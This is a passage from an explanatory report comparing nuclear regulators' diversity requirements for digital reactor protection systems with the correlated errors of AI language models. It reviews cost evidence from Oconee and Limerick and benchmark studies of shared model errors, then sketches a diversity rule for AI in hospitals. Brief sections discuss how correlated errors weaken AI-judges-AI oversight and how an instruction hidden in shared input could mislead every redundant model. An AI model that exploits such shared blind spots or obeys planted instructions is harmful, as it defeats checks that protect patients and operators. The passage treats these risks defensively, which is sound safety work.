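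None of those problems was about diversity, but diversity was among the NRC's concerns when it accepted the application for review, along with communication between systems, software quality and testing. The dispute over the large pipe break may also have caused some of the earlier delay, because Duke put off designing that backup while it waited for an answer in 2003. The rule therefore probably explains part of the delay, but the record does not show how much.

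Oconee may have cost the industry more by discouraging other owners from upgrading. Hunton, England and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Safety-Related Instrumentation & Control Pilot Upgrade* that its cost and schedule overruns had a "chilling effect" that still held back modernization. Upgrades that owners never attempt do not appear in any project's accounts, so this cost could be large and still go mostly unrecorded. But owners were reacting to the whole licensing process, and the diversity requirement was only one part of it.

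The EPR offers even less evidence about cost. Regulators reviewed its control systems from 2009 to 2014, but those dates do not show how long the reviews delayed construction, and the public statements that settled the dispute did not include the cost of the changes. Regulators had also objected to the links between the systems, so the backups would account for only part of any delay.

### What Limerick's budget shows

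The latest large US upgrade is at Limerick, a Pennsylvania plant with two boiling-water reactors. Its owner, Constellation (2026), announced in January 2026 that the NRC had approved the $167 million modernization project. The federal government is paying part of the cost. The U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE Awards $50 Million in Cost-Share with Exelon Generation* (2021) announced the award to the plant's owner at the time, whose generating business later became Constellation.

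HigherGov, a website that compiles federal award data, lists a much larger total of $301.4 million for an agreement that runs from October 2021 to July 2027, with $49.4 million from the federal government and $252.0 million from other sources. The federal share is therefore about 16 percent of this total and 30 percent of the smaller one. The totals may cover different work, but neither Constellation's announcement nor the award listing explains the difference.

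Neither total lists the backup's cost separately, and both cover much more than reactor protection. The project replaces electronics in 20 plant systems and redesigns the control room. Hunton, England and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Related Instrumentation and Control Pilot Upgrade*, explain that Constellation is adding the backup to the control system that already runs the turbine, so the company did not have to buy a separate platform. That system will also take over the equipment for failed shutdowns, which the 1984 rule requires anyway.

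The diversity policy therefore accounts only for the cost of the extra backup functions, their connections and tests, and the diversity assessment. These are probably a small share of the $167 million budget, but any exact percentage would be a guess.

Putting the backup on the same control system as the turbine saves money but makes the two less independent, because one defect could disturb the turbine and disable the backup at the same time. The plant would lose the safety function only if the main protection system also failed, so the saving may be worth it.

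Limerick's engineers also planned for a backup from the start, assuming that the diversity assessment would call for one. At Oconee, Duke first tried to avoid a backup and later agreed to two. Adding functions to an unfinished design usually costs less than changing a finished one, so settling the question late may have caused some of the expense at Oconee.

An owner that relies on existing equipment still has to check each piece in detail. Constellation found that one trip on reactor water level, although independent of the new protection system, used a programmable logic controller. According to a document on file with the NRC, Constellation submitted its diversity assessment early and asked for a decision by August 14, 2022, but later withdrew the request for separate approval and let the NRC consider the assessment within the main review.

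The project's first phase, which settled the scope of the whole upgrade, took nearly a year and several million dollars. Hunton and colleagues expected later projects to spend less by reusing its documents.

### Training, complexity and false starts

A backup has running costs for as long as the plant operates, because technicians have to test it and the plant has to stock its parts, which usually differ from those of the main system. An upgrade can reduce these costs elsewhere. At Limerick, the new protection system combines the functions of several old ones and should have about 75 percent fewer parts. Owners want fewer kinds of equipment, but the NRC's policy gives them a reason to keep at least two.

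Oconee's backups also changed the operators' work. Both start their pumps when the reactor's cooling water loses pressure, which also happens during a planned shutdown. Operators therefore have to bypass the backups at the right moment, as they do with the main system. If they forget, the pumps may start unnecessarily. If they leave a backup bypassed after the reactor restarts, the plant runs without its protection, although lights in the control room show the position of the switch.

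Baxter listed several defenses against false starts. Neither a single bad signal nor a loss of power can start the pumps. Operators also have a separate override button, because the low-pressure pumps can be damaged if they run for long without delivering water.

Some of the consequences became clear only late in the project. Nuclear News reported that simulator training, system testing and the writing of procedures had shown that diverse backups can change how operators should run the systems. It is much better to learn this in a simulator than during an accident, but the simulator work adds to the effort a backup requires.

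False starts matter more when the plant rarely needs the backup. Suppose a backup starts by mistake once in 100 years, and one false start in a million leads to core damage. That adds one accident in 100 million years. If the backup protects only against a pipe break that happens once in 10,000 years, and the main software fails once in 10,000 demands, the backup prevents at most one accident in 100 million years, so at best it offsets the risk it adds.

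For an event that happens every year, the same backup could prevent up to one accident per 10,000 years, and the harm from false starts would be negligible. The EPR regulators' warning that adding a system does not always increase safety therefore applies mainly to backups for rare accidents, such as Oconee's low-pressure backup.

### What it costs to wait

The industry's most serious criticism is that the rule made plants less safe by keeping old equipment in service. The financial cost of old equipment is fairly well documented. Hunton and colleagues (2020) found that the cost of parts for one of Limerick's old systems was growing by more than 20 percent a year, compared with 3 to 5 percent for the industry. Prices were rising, aging parts were failing more often, and few suppliers were left. At 20 percent a year, the cost doubles in less than four years.

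That rate may not be typical. The researchers investigated because plant staff had complained about rising prices, so they may well have chosen one of the worst systems. The Department of Energy paid for the research through Idaho National Laboratory, whose program promotes modernization, and the plant's owner and two consulting firms helped write the report. The report explains how to calculate an upgrade's savings in labor, parts and inventory, but it gives no total for Limerick; those figures went into a proprietary version.

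Even a reliable total would measure the value of modernizing, not the cost of the diversity policy. The two would be equal only if the policy had stopped the upgrade, and Limerick is going ahead with a backup. Its owner approved the design work in December 2020, more than two years before the Commission expanded the policy. By then, Hunton and colleagues thought a quicker NRC review process had largely removed the regulatory barriers. Federal money also helped, so Limerick does not show that an owner would have taken the risk alone.

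Experience in other countries also suggests that a diversity rule need not prevent modernization. According to Nuclear Engineering International, reactors in France, Japan, South Korea and Britain had fully digital protection systems before Oconee did, and all four countries require plants to cope with a software common-cause failure. The comparison is imperfect, because a digital system and its backup are easier to install in a new plant than in an old one.

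The rule also left many upgrades alone. The NRC does not ask for a full diversity assessment of less important systems. Duke completed eight digital upgrades at Oconee between 1998 and 2008, in a program that began after weaknesses in the analog controls had caused reactor trips. Campbell gave these figures for the utility whose new feedwater and turbine controls reduced reactor trips:

| Upgrade | Reduction in related reactor trips |
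|---|---|
| Feedwater controls, boiling-water reactors | 95% |
| Turbine controls, boiling-water reactors | 83% |
| Turbine controls, pressurized-water reactors | 74% |

These are large benefits, but plants obtained them without replacing their protection systems. Fewer trips also mean fewer demands on the old protection system.

The safety risk of keeping an old protection system is much harder to estimate. Many worn parts on the trip side fail safely, so they mostly cost the plant electricity sales. Worn parts in the emergency cooling circuits are more dangerous because those circuits need current to act.

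Zhang and colleagues estimate that an analog trip system fails 4.3 times in a million demands and a digital one 1.3 times. With one demand a year, a ten-year delay in replacing the analog system would add roughly 30 in a million to the chance that the reactor fails to trip automatically. But if the software were ten times less reliable than they estimate, the digital system would fail 13 times in a million demands, and the delay would make the plant safer.

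With a backup, the case for upgrading depends less on that estimate. If the upgrade gave a plant its first backup, and that backup was independent and failed once in 100 demands, the new system and its backup would fail together about 0.13 times in a million demands, even with the worse software. The old analog system alone would fail about 30 times as often.

### What a fair comparison would need

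Project totals cannot settle the dispute. Oconee's total is about $83 million per reactor and Limerick's $167 million is about $84 million per reactor, but the two upgrades cover different equipment and are 15 years apart, so the match is probably a coincidence. Other totals are even less useful. The American Nuclear Society's *Modernizing I&C for operations and maintenance, one phase at a time* gives a price of $5.45 billion for the Surry and North Anna plants, but that covers all the projects connected with extending their licenses.

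A better method would be to price one upgrade twice, with and without the backup. Owners could ask bidders to quote for the backup as a separate item, then publish the difference. They should leave out anything that other rules require, such as the equipment for failed shutdowns, and add back any public subsidy or waived review fee, because these lower the owner's bill without reducing the cost of the work. Limerick's owner planned to ask the NRC for a fee waiver.

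An owner who left out the backup and relied on NEI's hazard analysis or a risk calculation would still need engineers to prepare it, the NRC to review it, and perhaps other design features to make up for the missing backup. The saving is the cost of the backup minus these costs. Both should be counted over the life of the plant, because a backup that is cheap to install could be expensive to test and maintain for 40 years.

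The safety side of the analysis needs one assumption about how reliable the software is. If it is very reliable, delaying an upgrade did some harm and a backup adds little. If it is not, the delay did less harm, or none, and the backup is worth much more. It would be inconsistent to count the harm from delay under the first assumption and value the backup under the second.

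## Whether different AI models fail independently

A second AI model costs far less to add than a second protection system. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) spent about $270 on experiments testing as many as 67 models from 21 providers. But extra models are worth adding only if they fail on different questions.

Model diversity means using AI models that differ in provider, training or kind so that they do not make the same errors. In the programming experiments, AI agents wrote code that engineers could test before using it, but when a model itself reads an X-ray or judges another model's answer, its mistakes take effect at once. Nearly all the measurements come from testing large language models, which generate text, on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions).

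### What models from different companies share

Companies first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, much of it from the public web. They then tune it to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. According to *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), the major models have similar architectures, the same prediction task and overlapping tuning methods.

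A mistake in widely copied text can mislead several AI models, much as a mistake in a shared specification can mislead every programming team that receives it. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) tested what four models knew about historical writing systems. After adjustment for how common each feature really is, the models' rates of wrongly attributing features to scripts had correlations between 0.86 and 0.95, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Shared training text is a natural explanation, but shared methods could also explain the result.

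Companies also train models on text that other models wrote. According to *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026), the outputs of different model families increasingly resemble one another, and training on model-written text reduces variety further. A company that tunes its model on a rival's answers may also copy the rival's mistakes.

Two products with different names can even have the same base model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared a Google model with one from the company Writer. When both models missed a question, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87 percent of the time, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the models. This may be the AI equivalent of Preckshot's two suppliers selling the same circuit boards under different labels.

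Models may also run on the same cloud host and the same serving software. This is mainly a risk for outages.

### Allowing for accuracy

Two accurate models often agree simply because both are right. If each is right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of questions. Researchers correct for this in several ways.

Kim and colleagues counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer to questions that both missed. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the wrong answers matched 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if the models had picked wrong options at random. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. These figures measure how often comparing two models' answers would miss the error when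 both are wrong, but not how often both are wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured agreement beyond what accuracy would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree, so κ is 0 for independent models and 1 for identical ones. If the two models in the example agreed on 91 percent of questions instead of 82 percent, κ would be 0.5. The full version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model assigns to each option.

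Neither method accounts for some questions being harder than others. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, added question difficulty to the baseline and reanalyzed the same two leaderboards. Much of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' answers, so a blind spot common to all the models would look like a hard question. When they analyzed only OpenAI's models, which probably have a lot in common, the correlation fell to the level of noise. It reappeared as they added other companies' models.

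I think this dispute matters less for redundancy than for whether AI models have become too alike. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, separately written programs fail together because some inputs are harder than others. If both of a plant's models fail, the plant is no safer because the question was hard. The useful baseline for redundancy is therefore the product of the two failure rates, which is the rate of joint failure that independence predicts. *A Differential Theory of Quality-Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection* (2026) reports that models failed on the same items a median of 57 percent more often than that.

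### Whether better models share more errors

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same band. The more accurate the models, the more similar their mistakes were. Kim and colleagues found the same trend after controlling for company, architecture and size. Newer models have since replaced the ones used in these studies.

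Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, used more recent models as judges that picked the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each judged 91 to 93 percent of 400 pairs correctly, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Five small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, averaged 66 percent accuracy, and their errors had a correlation of 0.20.

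The correlation can be turned into a rate of joint failure. If the judges are wrong with probabilities *p*_A and *p*_B and their errors have correlation *r*, then

P(both wrong) = *p*_A × *p*_B + *r* × √(*p*_A(1 − *p*_A) × *p*_B(1 − *p*_B))

The last term is a covariance, as in Littlewood and Miller's formula. The study's averages give roughly these results:

| Pair of judges | Both wrong if independent | Both wrong | Share of the first judge's errors that the second repeats |
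|---|---|---|---|
| Two leading models | 0.6% | 4.8% | 60% |
| Two open-weight models | 12% | 16% | 47% |
| A leading model, then an open-weight one | 2.7% | 3.6% | 45% |

The leading models fail together less often than the open-weight ones because they are rarely wrong. But a second leading model catches only about 40 percent of the first one's errors, whereas one that failed independently would catch 92 percent. The open-weight judge catches slightly more, but it also wrongly disagrees with the leading model on about 30 percent of all cases, which in a protection system would cause frequent spurious actuations.

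Each leading judge made only about 30 errors on these 400 pairs, so although the measured correlation was 0.56, the true correlation could plausibly be from 0.42 to 0.68. The cause of the trend is also uncertain. Goel and colleagues saw a stronger trend in models tuned to follow instructions, but when Hossain and colleagues tuned three small models with one common method, the correlation fell slightly. The trend may not hold for every task, since Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models overlapped less with other models on programming problems.

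### Another provider or another kind of model

Changing the provider helps surprisingly little. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, ran 18,000 missions in which one AI agent handed its work to another, and a program scored both against fixed rules. With two copies of one small model, both agents failed on 90 percent of the missions on which either did. The table compares this share, and the correlations from other studies, for different models from one provider and from several. The measures differ, so only figures in the same row are comparable:

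| Study | Measure | Same provider | Different providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | Correlation of judging errors | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Chen, mixed questions | Correlation of errors | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | Correlation of errors | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues | Both failed, as a share of missions where either did | 74% | 79% |

The alternative model from the same provider was weaker and often failed alone, which lowers the share, so the last row does not mean that changing provider makes things worse. After allowing for this, Bhardwaj and colleagues found no reliable effect of provider once the models differed.

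In their raw counts, however, two copies of one model both failed on 36 percent of missions, and two models from different providers both failed on 33 percent. If the failures had been independent, the figure would have been about 14 percent. Some of this overlap may come from the handoff, because a bad result from the first agent misleads the second. But failures were also strongly associated in two other arrangements, where the agents worked separately.

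A company's name is therefore a poor guide, much as it was for Preckshot. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) instead used a compression program to measure how much structure two models' texts had in common. They collected 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models, then tested the models on ten unrelated benchmarks. They corrected the overlap in wrong answers for each model's accuracy and for how tempting each wrong answer was to the other models. The corrected overlap fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the most different ones. Similarity in the texts' meaning predicted almost none of this overlap. The method could help engineers choose between candidate pairs, but even the most different pairs shared more errors than chance would produce.

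A different kind of model may help more. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) compared several language models with RoBERTa, an older type that researchers train to sort text into categories. The newer models' errors overlapped less with RoBERTa's than with one another's. The overlap with RoBERTa was 0.24 and 0.27 in two tasks, still well above the 0.13 expected from independent errors in one of them.

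People also tend to make different errors from the models. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison on 2,133 written medical cases, in which physicians' errors differed from the models' errors more than the models' errors differed from each other. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Both results fit Almeida and colleagues' finding that the best pair on two problems was a human-written program and an AI-written one.

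The correlation between two models depends as much on the task as on which models are paired. Claude and Gemini had a correlation of 0.74 in that forecasting test, but only 0.12 across 62 tasks in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), where another group of models averaged 0.90. The two studies may have used different versions of Claude and Gemini, but a buyer who had seen only one result would badly misjudge the pair's correlation in the other study.

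The evidence from translation is more encouraging. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) examined four models' English translations of Pali Buddhist texts and found 150 passages with at least one major error. In 132 of them, only one model had made such an error. But the reviewers judged only the translations that differed most from published ones, so they could have missed errors that several models shared.

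Multiple-choice tests may understate how often AI models fail on the same questions. Chen gave models 79 graduate-level science questions, both with and without answer options. With options, each question was answered correctly by at least one model. Without them, all the models failed on the same 10 questions. One explanation is that when there are only a few options, some model in a large group will probably guess right.

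### What a second model adds in practice

Chen tested all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models. On average, a majority vote was less accurate than the group's best member, by 2 points on easier questions and 10 on harder ones, because two weaker models could outvote a strong one. When the models were about equally accurate, a mixed group beat repeated answers from the best single model by about 2.7 points.

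*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar loss. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time, so the vote often selected that option.

At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the Colombian questions. A vote cannot take advantage of this because nothing identifies which model is right. Letting any one model stop the process allows a shutdown system to benefit, but this causes more false alarms.

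All 67 of Chen's models were wrong on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent. A statistical model fitted to how often pairs of models failed together predicted only about 2 percent. Chen proved that pairwise overlap cannot determine how often all the models in a larger group fail together, so engineers have to measure that rate directly. Some of the 17 shared failures could be errors in the answer key, which would mark correct answers as wrong.

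The closest thing to a test of deployed products comes from medicine. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave 32 real patient cases to seven assistants, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, through the interfaces the public uses. A surgeon graded the answers against what had happened to each patient, and a panel of physicians checked the grades. All seven failed the same 11 cases. Given their individual pass rates, about six shared failures would be expected if the assistants failed independently.

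On 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, a majority of the models chose the same wrong option, and on one hip X-ray all seven models missed the same second fracture. The surgeon had deliberately picked cases likely to fool the models, so the failure rates are weak evidence of how the models perform in everyday use. The study also didn't test physicians on the same cases.

Most of the models were wrong on between 8 and 80 percent of cases, whereas for reactor protection Britain's ONR is concerned with computers that fail about once in 10,000 demands. The overlap between models' failures could be higher or lower at such low rates than in these tests. As models improve, they may stop making their individual mistakes before their shared ones, or better training data may remove shared mistakes from all of them at once. A benchmark with a few hundred questions is too small to show which happens.

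Most benchmark questions are also posed one at a time and have known answers, unlike the demands on a system that runs for years. A provider can replace a model at any time, which would outdate earlier measurements of how much its errors overlap with another model's.

### Shared outages and hostile inputs

Everything measured so far concerns shared wrong answers. Two models that never made the same mistake could still stop working at the same moment or fall for the same attack, and each problem needs its own remedy:

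| Shared failure | What the rest of the system receives | What reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | Plausible answers that agree | Models or other methods with different errors |
| Outage | No answer, or a late one | Separate hosts and networks, a local fallback, a safe default |
| Hostile input | An answer that suits the attacker | Keeping untrusted input out, limits on what the system may do |

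Tieman and Markou reached 29 of their 38 models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, and Chen used the same service. This is sensible for an experiment, but a control system that reached its models the same way would lose most of them if the service went down, however different their answers were.

Suppose two models are each unavailable for one hour in 1,000. If their outages are independent, both are down for one hour in a million. If a tenth of each model's downtime comes from a host they share, both are down for about one hour in 10,000, or 100 times as often.

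Outages and wrong answers can require different remedies. A copy of the same model on another company's servers protects against an outage, but it repeats most of the wrong answers. Two different models on one host share fewer wrong answers, but an outage at that host can stop both.

In one of Bhardwaj and colleagues' side experiments, a model returned empty text on 1,352 of 2,000 missions under the settings they had fixed in advance. A watchdog timer would have caught those outages, but it would not catch a confident wrong answer.

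Hostile inputs are a harder problem, and none of these studies measured how often a single hostile input defeats several models. A benchmark averages over many questions, but an attacker can search for one input that works and send it every time. Two models that fail together on one in a million ordinary inputs could then fail together on every attempt.

Redundant models would usually read the same message or document, just as a reactor's divisions measure the same water. An instruction hidden in that text reaches all of them. A fixed limit on valve movements or payments would still hold, because it does not depend on what the models have read.

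## What a diversity rule for AI in critical systems would require

The NRC accepts a backup that does a different job from the main system, and operators acting by hand can serve as the backup if they have enough time. Under a rule for AI that copied this policy, a fixed limit on payments or valve movements could count as a backup even though it does none of the AI model's work. The rule would not require anyone to buy a second model.

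### The nuclear policy rewritten for AI

The NRC's policy has four points. For an organization that relies on AI in a critical service, such as a hospital, they might become:

1. Assess the whole service, including its staff and other equipment, in a depth that matches the harm an error could do.
2. Assume that every copy of the model makes the same error at once, and work out the consequences for each situation the service has to handle.
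3. Show that other measures prevent the error or limit its harm, or that the harm would be small. Otherwise, provide a backup and document why it is unlikely to make the same error.
4. Keep displays and controls that work without the model, so that staff can see what is happening and act by hand.

A "copy" is harder to define for AI than for reactors. Nuclear engineers know which divisions run the same program, but an AI buyer may not know which products share a base model, because two companies can sell products built on the same one under different names. The rule would have to treat such products as copies and require providers to disclose which base model they use.

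A model can fail by giving no answers, by getting everything wrong, or by getting one kind of case wrong while it handles the rest normally. The last may well be the most dangerous, because the model's overall performance still looks good.

The backup would also have to act much more often than a reactor's diverse backup, which may never be needed, because many AI models make errors every day. A hospital's backup would be part of the ordinary service and would need enough staff to respond to its alarms.

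Most of the work would go into the documented reason in the third point. A hospital could start from the kinds of difference Preckshot listed for reactors, such as separate measurements, a different technology and different developers. It should also test the backup on cases the main model got wrong, because a backup can be very accurate overall and still fail on most of them.

### Backups for one hospital group

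Suppose a hospital group treats 100,000 patients a year, and 10,000 of them deteriorate dangerously on the ward. An AI model reads patients' records and flags those who need urgent attention. It misses 500 of the 10,000 and wrongly flags 4,500 (5 percent) of the other 90,000. Staff respond if either the model or its backup raises an alarm.

If the backup misses 10 percent of the 500 patients, 50 go unnoticed, but if it repeats 60 percent of the model's errors, 300 do. The table compares several possible backups using hypothetical figures, although 60 percent is roughly the overlap that Hossain and colleagues' results imply for two leading models on a different task. The rows for the score and the nurses assume that the score's and the nurses' errors are independent of the model's.

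| Backup | Share of the model's 500 misses that it repeats | Patients that both miss | Patients missed in a year if the model flags nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another provider's model | 60% | 300 | 500 |
| Fixed early-warning score | 50% | 250 | 5,000 |
| Nurses who check every patient on schedule | 20% | 100 | 2,000 |
| Nurses who skip half their checks if the model raises no alarm | 60% | 300 | 6,000 |
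| Score, plus nurses who make every check | 10% | 50 | 1,000 |

An early-warning score adds up points for abnormal vital signs, such as fast breathing or low blood pressure, and raises an alarm above a fixed total. In this example, the score alone misses ten times as many patients as the other provider's model. But pairing the main model with the score leaves fewer patients unnoticed than pairing it with the other provider's model, because the score misses different patients than the main model does.

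The hospital would have to check that assumption. Beta blockers, a common type of heart drug, slow the pulse, so a deteriorating patient who takes them may keep a normal heart rate, which could mislead both the score and the AI model. If the score missed 80 percent of the patients the model misses, both would miss 400 patients, and the other provider's model would be the better backup. The score and the model may also read the same electronic record, so one mistyped blood pressure could keep both from raising an alarm. A score that takes its readings directly from bedside monitors would avoid that error.

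The score also causes more false alarms. If it flags 10 percent of the patients who are not deteriorating, it adds 8,550 false alarms a year, or 34 for each extra deteriorating patient it finds. If the other provider's model raises as many false alarms as the main one and 60 percent of them are the same, it adds 1,800, or 9 for each extra patient. A hospital short of nurses might reasonably prefer the other provider's model.

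Nurses are the best single backup in the table as long as they keep checking, but if they skip half the checks, they are no better than the other provider's model. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (CNSC, ONR and NRC, 2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators, describes how people can come to trust an AI system that usually works, stop monitoring it, and stop being an effective backup. The hospital could guard against this by keeping a fixed schedule of checks, or by having nurses record their own judgment before they see the model's.

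The ranking changes if a bad update or an outage stops the model from flagging anyone. The other provider's model is then easily the best replacement, as long as the same cause does not affect it. A hospital that could afford both might keep a second model for outages and rely on nurses and the score to catch ordinary errors.

If the model stopped flagging patients entirely, staff would quickly notice, because it normally flags about 38 a day. Suppose instead that an update makes it miss every patient on beta blockers, who made up 10 percent of the deteriorating patients it used to catch. The daily count would then fall by fewer than three, and staff who watched only the total would need about three weeks to distinguish the drop from ordinary variation. The hospital's assessment should therefore cover partial failures like this as well as total failure.

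### What nuclear regulators say about AI

Nuclear regulators have begun to apply similar reasoning to AI in nuclear plants, though they have mostly published principles and research so far. In the joint paper, which is neither a requirement nor formal guidance, CNSC, ONR and NRC sort uses of AI by how much harm a failure could do and how independently the AI acts. They want robust verification when a failure could be serious but people have time to check the output, as when AI helps to design a safety system. If there is no time to check, as with AI that optimizes protection functions, either the AI has to work properly or more robust equipment has to limit the consequences when it fails. The regulators also warn that a common-cause failure could affect AI systems at several reactor sites.

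Their reasons resemble those behind the 1993 software policy. They know of no method for quantifying an AI component's probability of failure, and they consider most AI systems too complex for testing alone to give significant assurance. They expect diversity, redundancy and separation to remain useful, and suggest using the simplest possible technology alongside the AI to contain its failures. They think the consequences of failure may be so severe in some uses that an owner would find it very hard to justify AI.

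One of their examples supports assessing the whole service instead of the model alone. An AI system analyzes maintenance records and recommends less maintenance on a plant's turbine. The turbine then trips more often, which trips the reactor, so the protection system has to act more often. An engineer who examined only the equipment that the AI controls would miss this, because the AI controls nothing.

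NCC Group's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study for ONR, explains a weakness in the advice to rely on simple technology. If conventional equipment could work out the right answer for every input, the plant would normally use that equipment instead of AI. A conventional backup that does the AI's whole job is therefore unlikely to exist, and the fallback is usually a person. Simple equipment can still limit what the AI does, for example by capping how far a valve opens, but tighter limits remove more of the benefit of using AI.

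This difficulty applies less to a backup with a narrower job. The hospital's early-warning score can't do everything the AI does, but it can find some of the patients the AI misses. NCC Group also thinks that some very complex behavior may only be possible to monitor with another AI system, which could share the first system's errors. It warns against using a model's own confidence value as a probability in reliability calculations, so a hospital should still check cases in which the model reports high confidence.

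ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (April 2026) describes two trial cases that ONR had discussed with plant owners and other regulators. In one, an AI system would examine radiographs of welds and clear those without unacceptable defects. A radiographer would review every film in which the AI found a defect that needed action, but would check the cleared films only periodically. If the radiographer rechecked a random one in ten of the cleared films, they would not see about nine in ten of the defects the AI had missed. ONR acknowledges that missed defects need other safeguards.

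ONR found no fundamental reason why either proposal would be incompatible with British rules, although it did not present this as a formal regulatory position. It is more cautious about uses where failure would have significant consequences, because research has not yet found suitable ways to assure their safety. But it sees signs that careful design of the whole system, including parts that do not use AI, could make some applications acceptable.

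Participants in an international exercise, including regulators, plant owners and technologists, reached similar conclusions about a hypothetical AI system that looks for anomalies in live plant data. They decided that an AI system's ability to explain its output is not enough where the safety implications are high, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reported that they insisted on diverse and redundant barriers if a plant used AI to justify running closer to its operating limits. A rule-based program or a physics model could corroborate the AI's output.

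The IAEA also recommends comparing a new AI system with a plant's existing method by running the two side by side. The existing method stays in charge, so the AI's failures have no consequences, and differences between the two may expose weaknesses in the old method. The IAEA describes this as a temporary stage, but a diversity rule might make it permanent for the most critical uses. The trial would also give the owner a first measurement of how often both methods fail together.

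In the United States, the NRC has so far relied mainly on its existing rules. In October 2024 it published a review of its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides. According to the NRC's summary, the review found the framework "generally sufficient" for AI, with some areas that need clarification. Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025) quoted Matt Dennis, a senior data scientist at the agency, saying much the same.

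The review identified possible gaps in 71 guides. Its recommendations, listed by Dennis (2025) in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, include guidance on building fail-safe features and detection into safety systems. The working group considered nine ways to proceed. It preferred guidance for particular uses and put a new rulemaking and making no changes among the least desirable options. The NRC's current work may appear under another name, because a September 2026 executive order led the agency to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its publications (NRC, *Super Intelligence*).

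### Where the comparison with reactors fails

Shutting down is usually the safe choice for a reactor, so its designers can make it trip whenever there is doubt. Some AI services have a similar option. A bank can hold a suspicious payment, and a warehouse robot can stop moving. The hospital has no such option, because flagging all 100,000 patients would help its staff about as little as flagging none. When a service has no safe state and its main model and backup disagree, someone has to decide which is right. If two models recommend different drugs for a patient, giving neither may be as harmful as choosing the wrong one.

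Reactor designers can also state exactly what their protection system should do, including the pressure at which it trips the reactor. Doctors may disagree about whether a patient was deteriorating, so a hospital cannot always tell whether its model was wrong. ONR notes that incomplete requirements leave a risk assessment without a clear reference point. The nuclear policy depends on the list of events in the plant's safety analysis, and nobody could write a similar list for a general-purpose assistant. The rule would therefore be much easier to apply to narrow tasks, such as flagging patients or reading radiographs.

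Frequent updates are also a problem, because any update to the main model or an AI backup could invalidate the documented reason for believing that they fail on different cases. According to NCC Group, changing the training data, the model or the training process alters an AI system's behavior in ways that nobody can feasibly predict, and may introduce errors that seem unrelated to the change.

Frequent updates make the overlap harder to measure. With 500 misses a year and no updates, the hospital could estimate a 60 percent overlap to within about 4 percentage points. If the main model changed every three months, each version would produce only about 125 misses, and the margin would grow to about 9 points. If the backup also changed every three months, midway between the main model's updates, each combination would last about six weeks and the margin would be about 12 points.

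The hospital could ask its providers to keep old versions available, and could avoid updating both models at once. It could also install each update at one site first and leave the other sites on the old version for a few weeks. Different versions of one design add little diversity in a reactor, but they protect well against a bad update.

AI is easier to regulate than reactor software in one respect. Nuclear regulators have to judge diversity mostly from differences in design, but a hospital with a second model might see both models fail on the same case 300 times a year, and could measure the overlap. These measurements would not help with a rare defect that has not yet appeared, so the hospital would still need to assume that such a failure will happen and plan for it.

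The NRC's policy also deals with one plant at a time, while a single AI model may serve a whole sector. Suppose two providers each serve half of a country's hospitals, and each hospital switches to the other provider if its own fails. Every hospital would satisfy the rule, but if one provider failed, the other's traffic would double almost at once, and without spare capacity it might fail too. Hospitals could not borrow staff from their neighbors, as they might during a local failure, because the neighbors would have the same problem. A sector regulator would have to know which main and backup models hospitals use and whether the providers have spare capacity. Running both models all the time would avoid the sudden jump in traffic but would cost more.

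Finally, the NRC can insist on a documented reason because a plant often needs its approval before changing a protection system. Aircraft and many medical devices also need approval before use, but most organizations can buy AI services without asking a regulator. Authorities without this approval power might have to rely on inspections, public contracts or liability after an accident.

Britain may be easier to copy than the American approach. British law holds the plant owner responsible for safety even when a contractor supplies the AI, and ONR expects the owner to know enough to judge what it buys. ONR also expects disputes over intellectual property when owners ask suppliers for evidence. A hospital would probably have less expertise and bargaining power than a nuclear plant, so it might need a regulator to make AI providers disclose their base models and hosts.

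### Whether to make the rule compulsory

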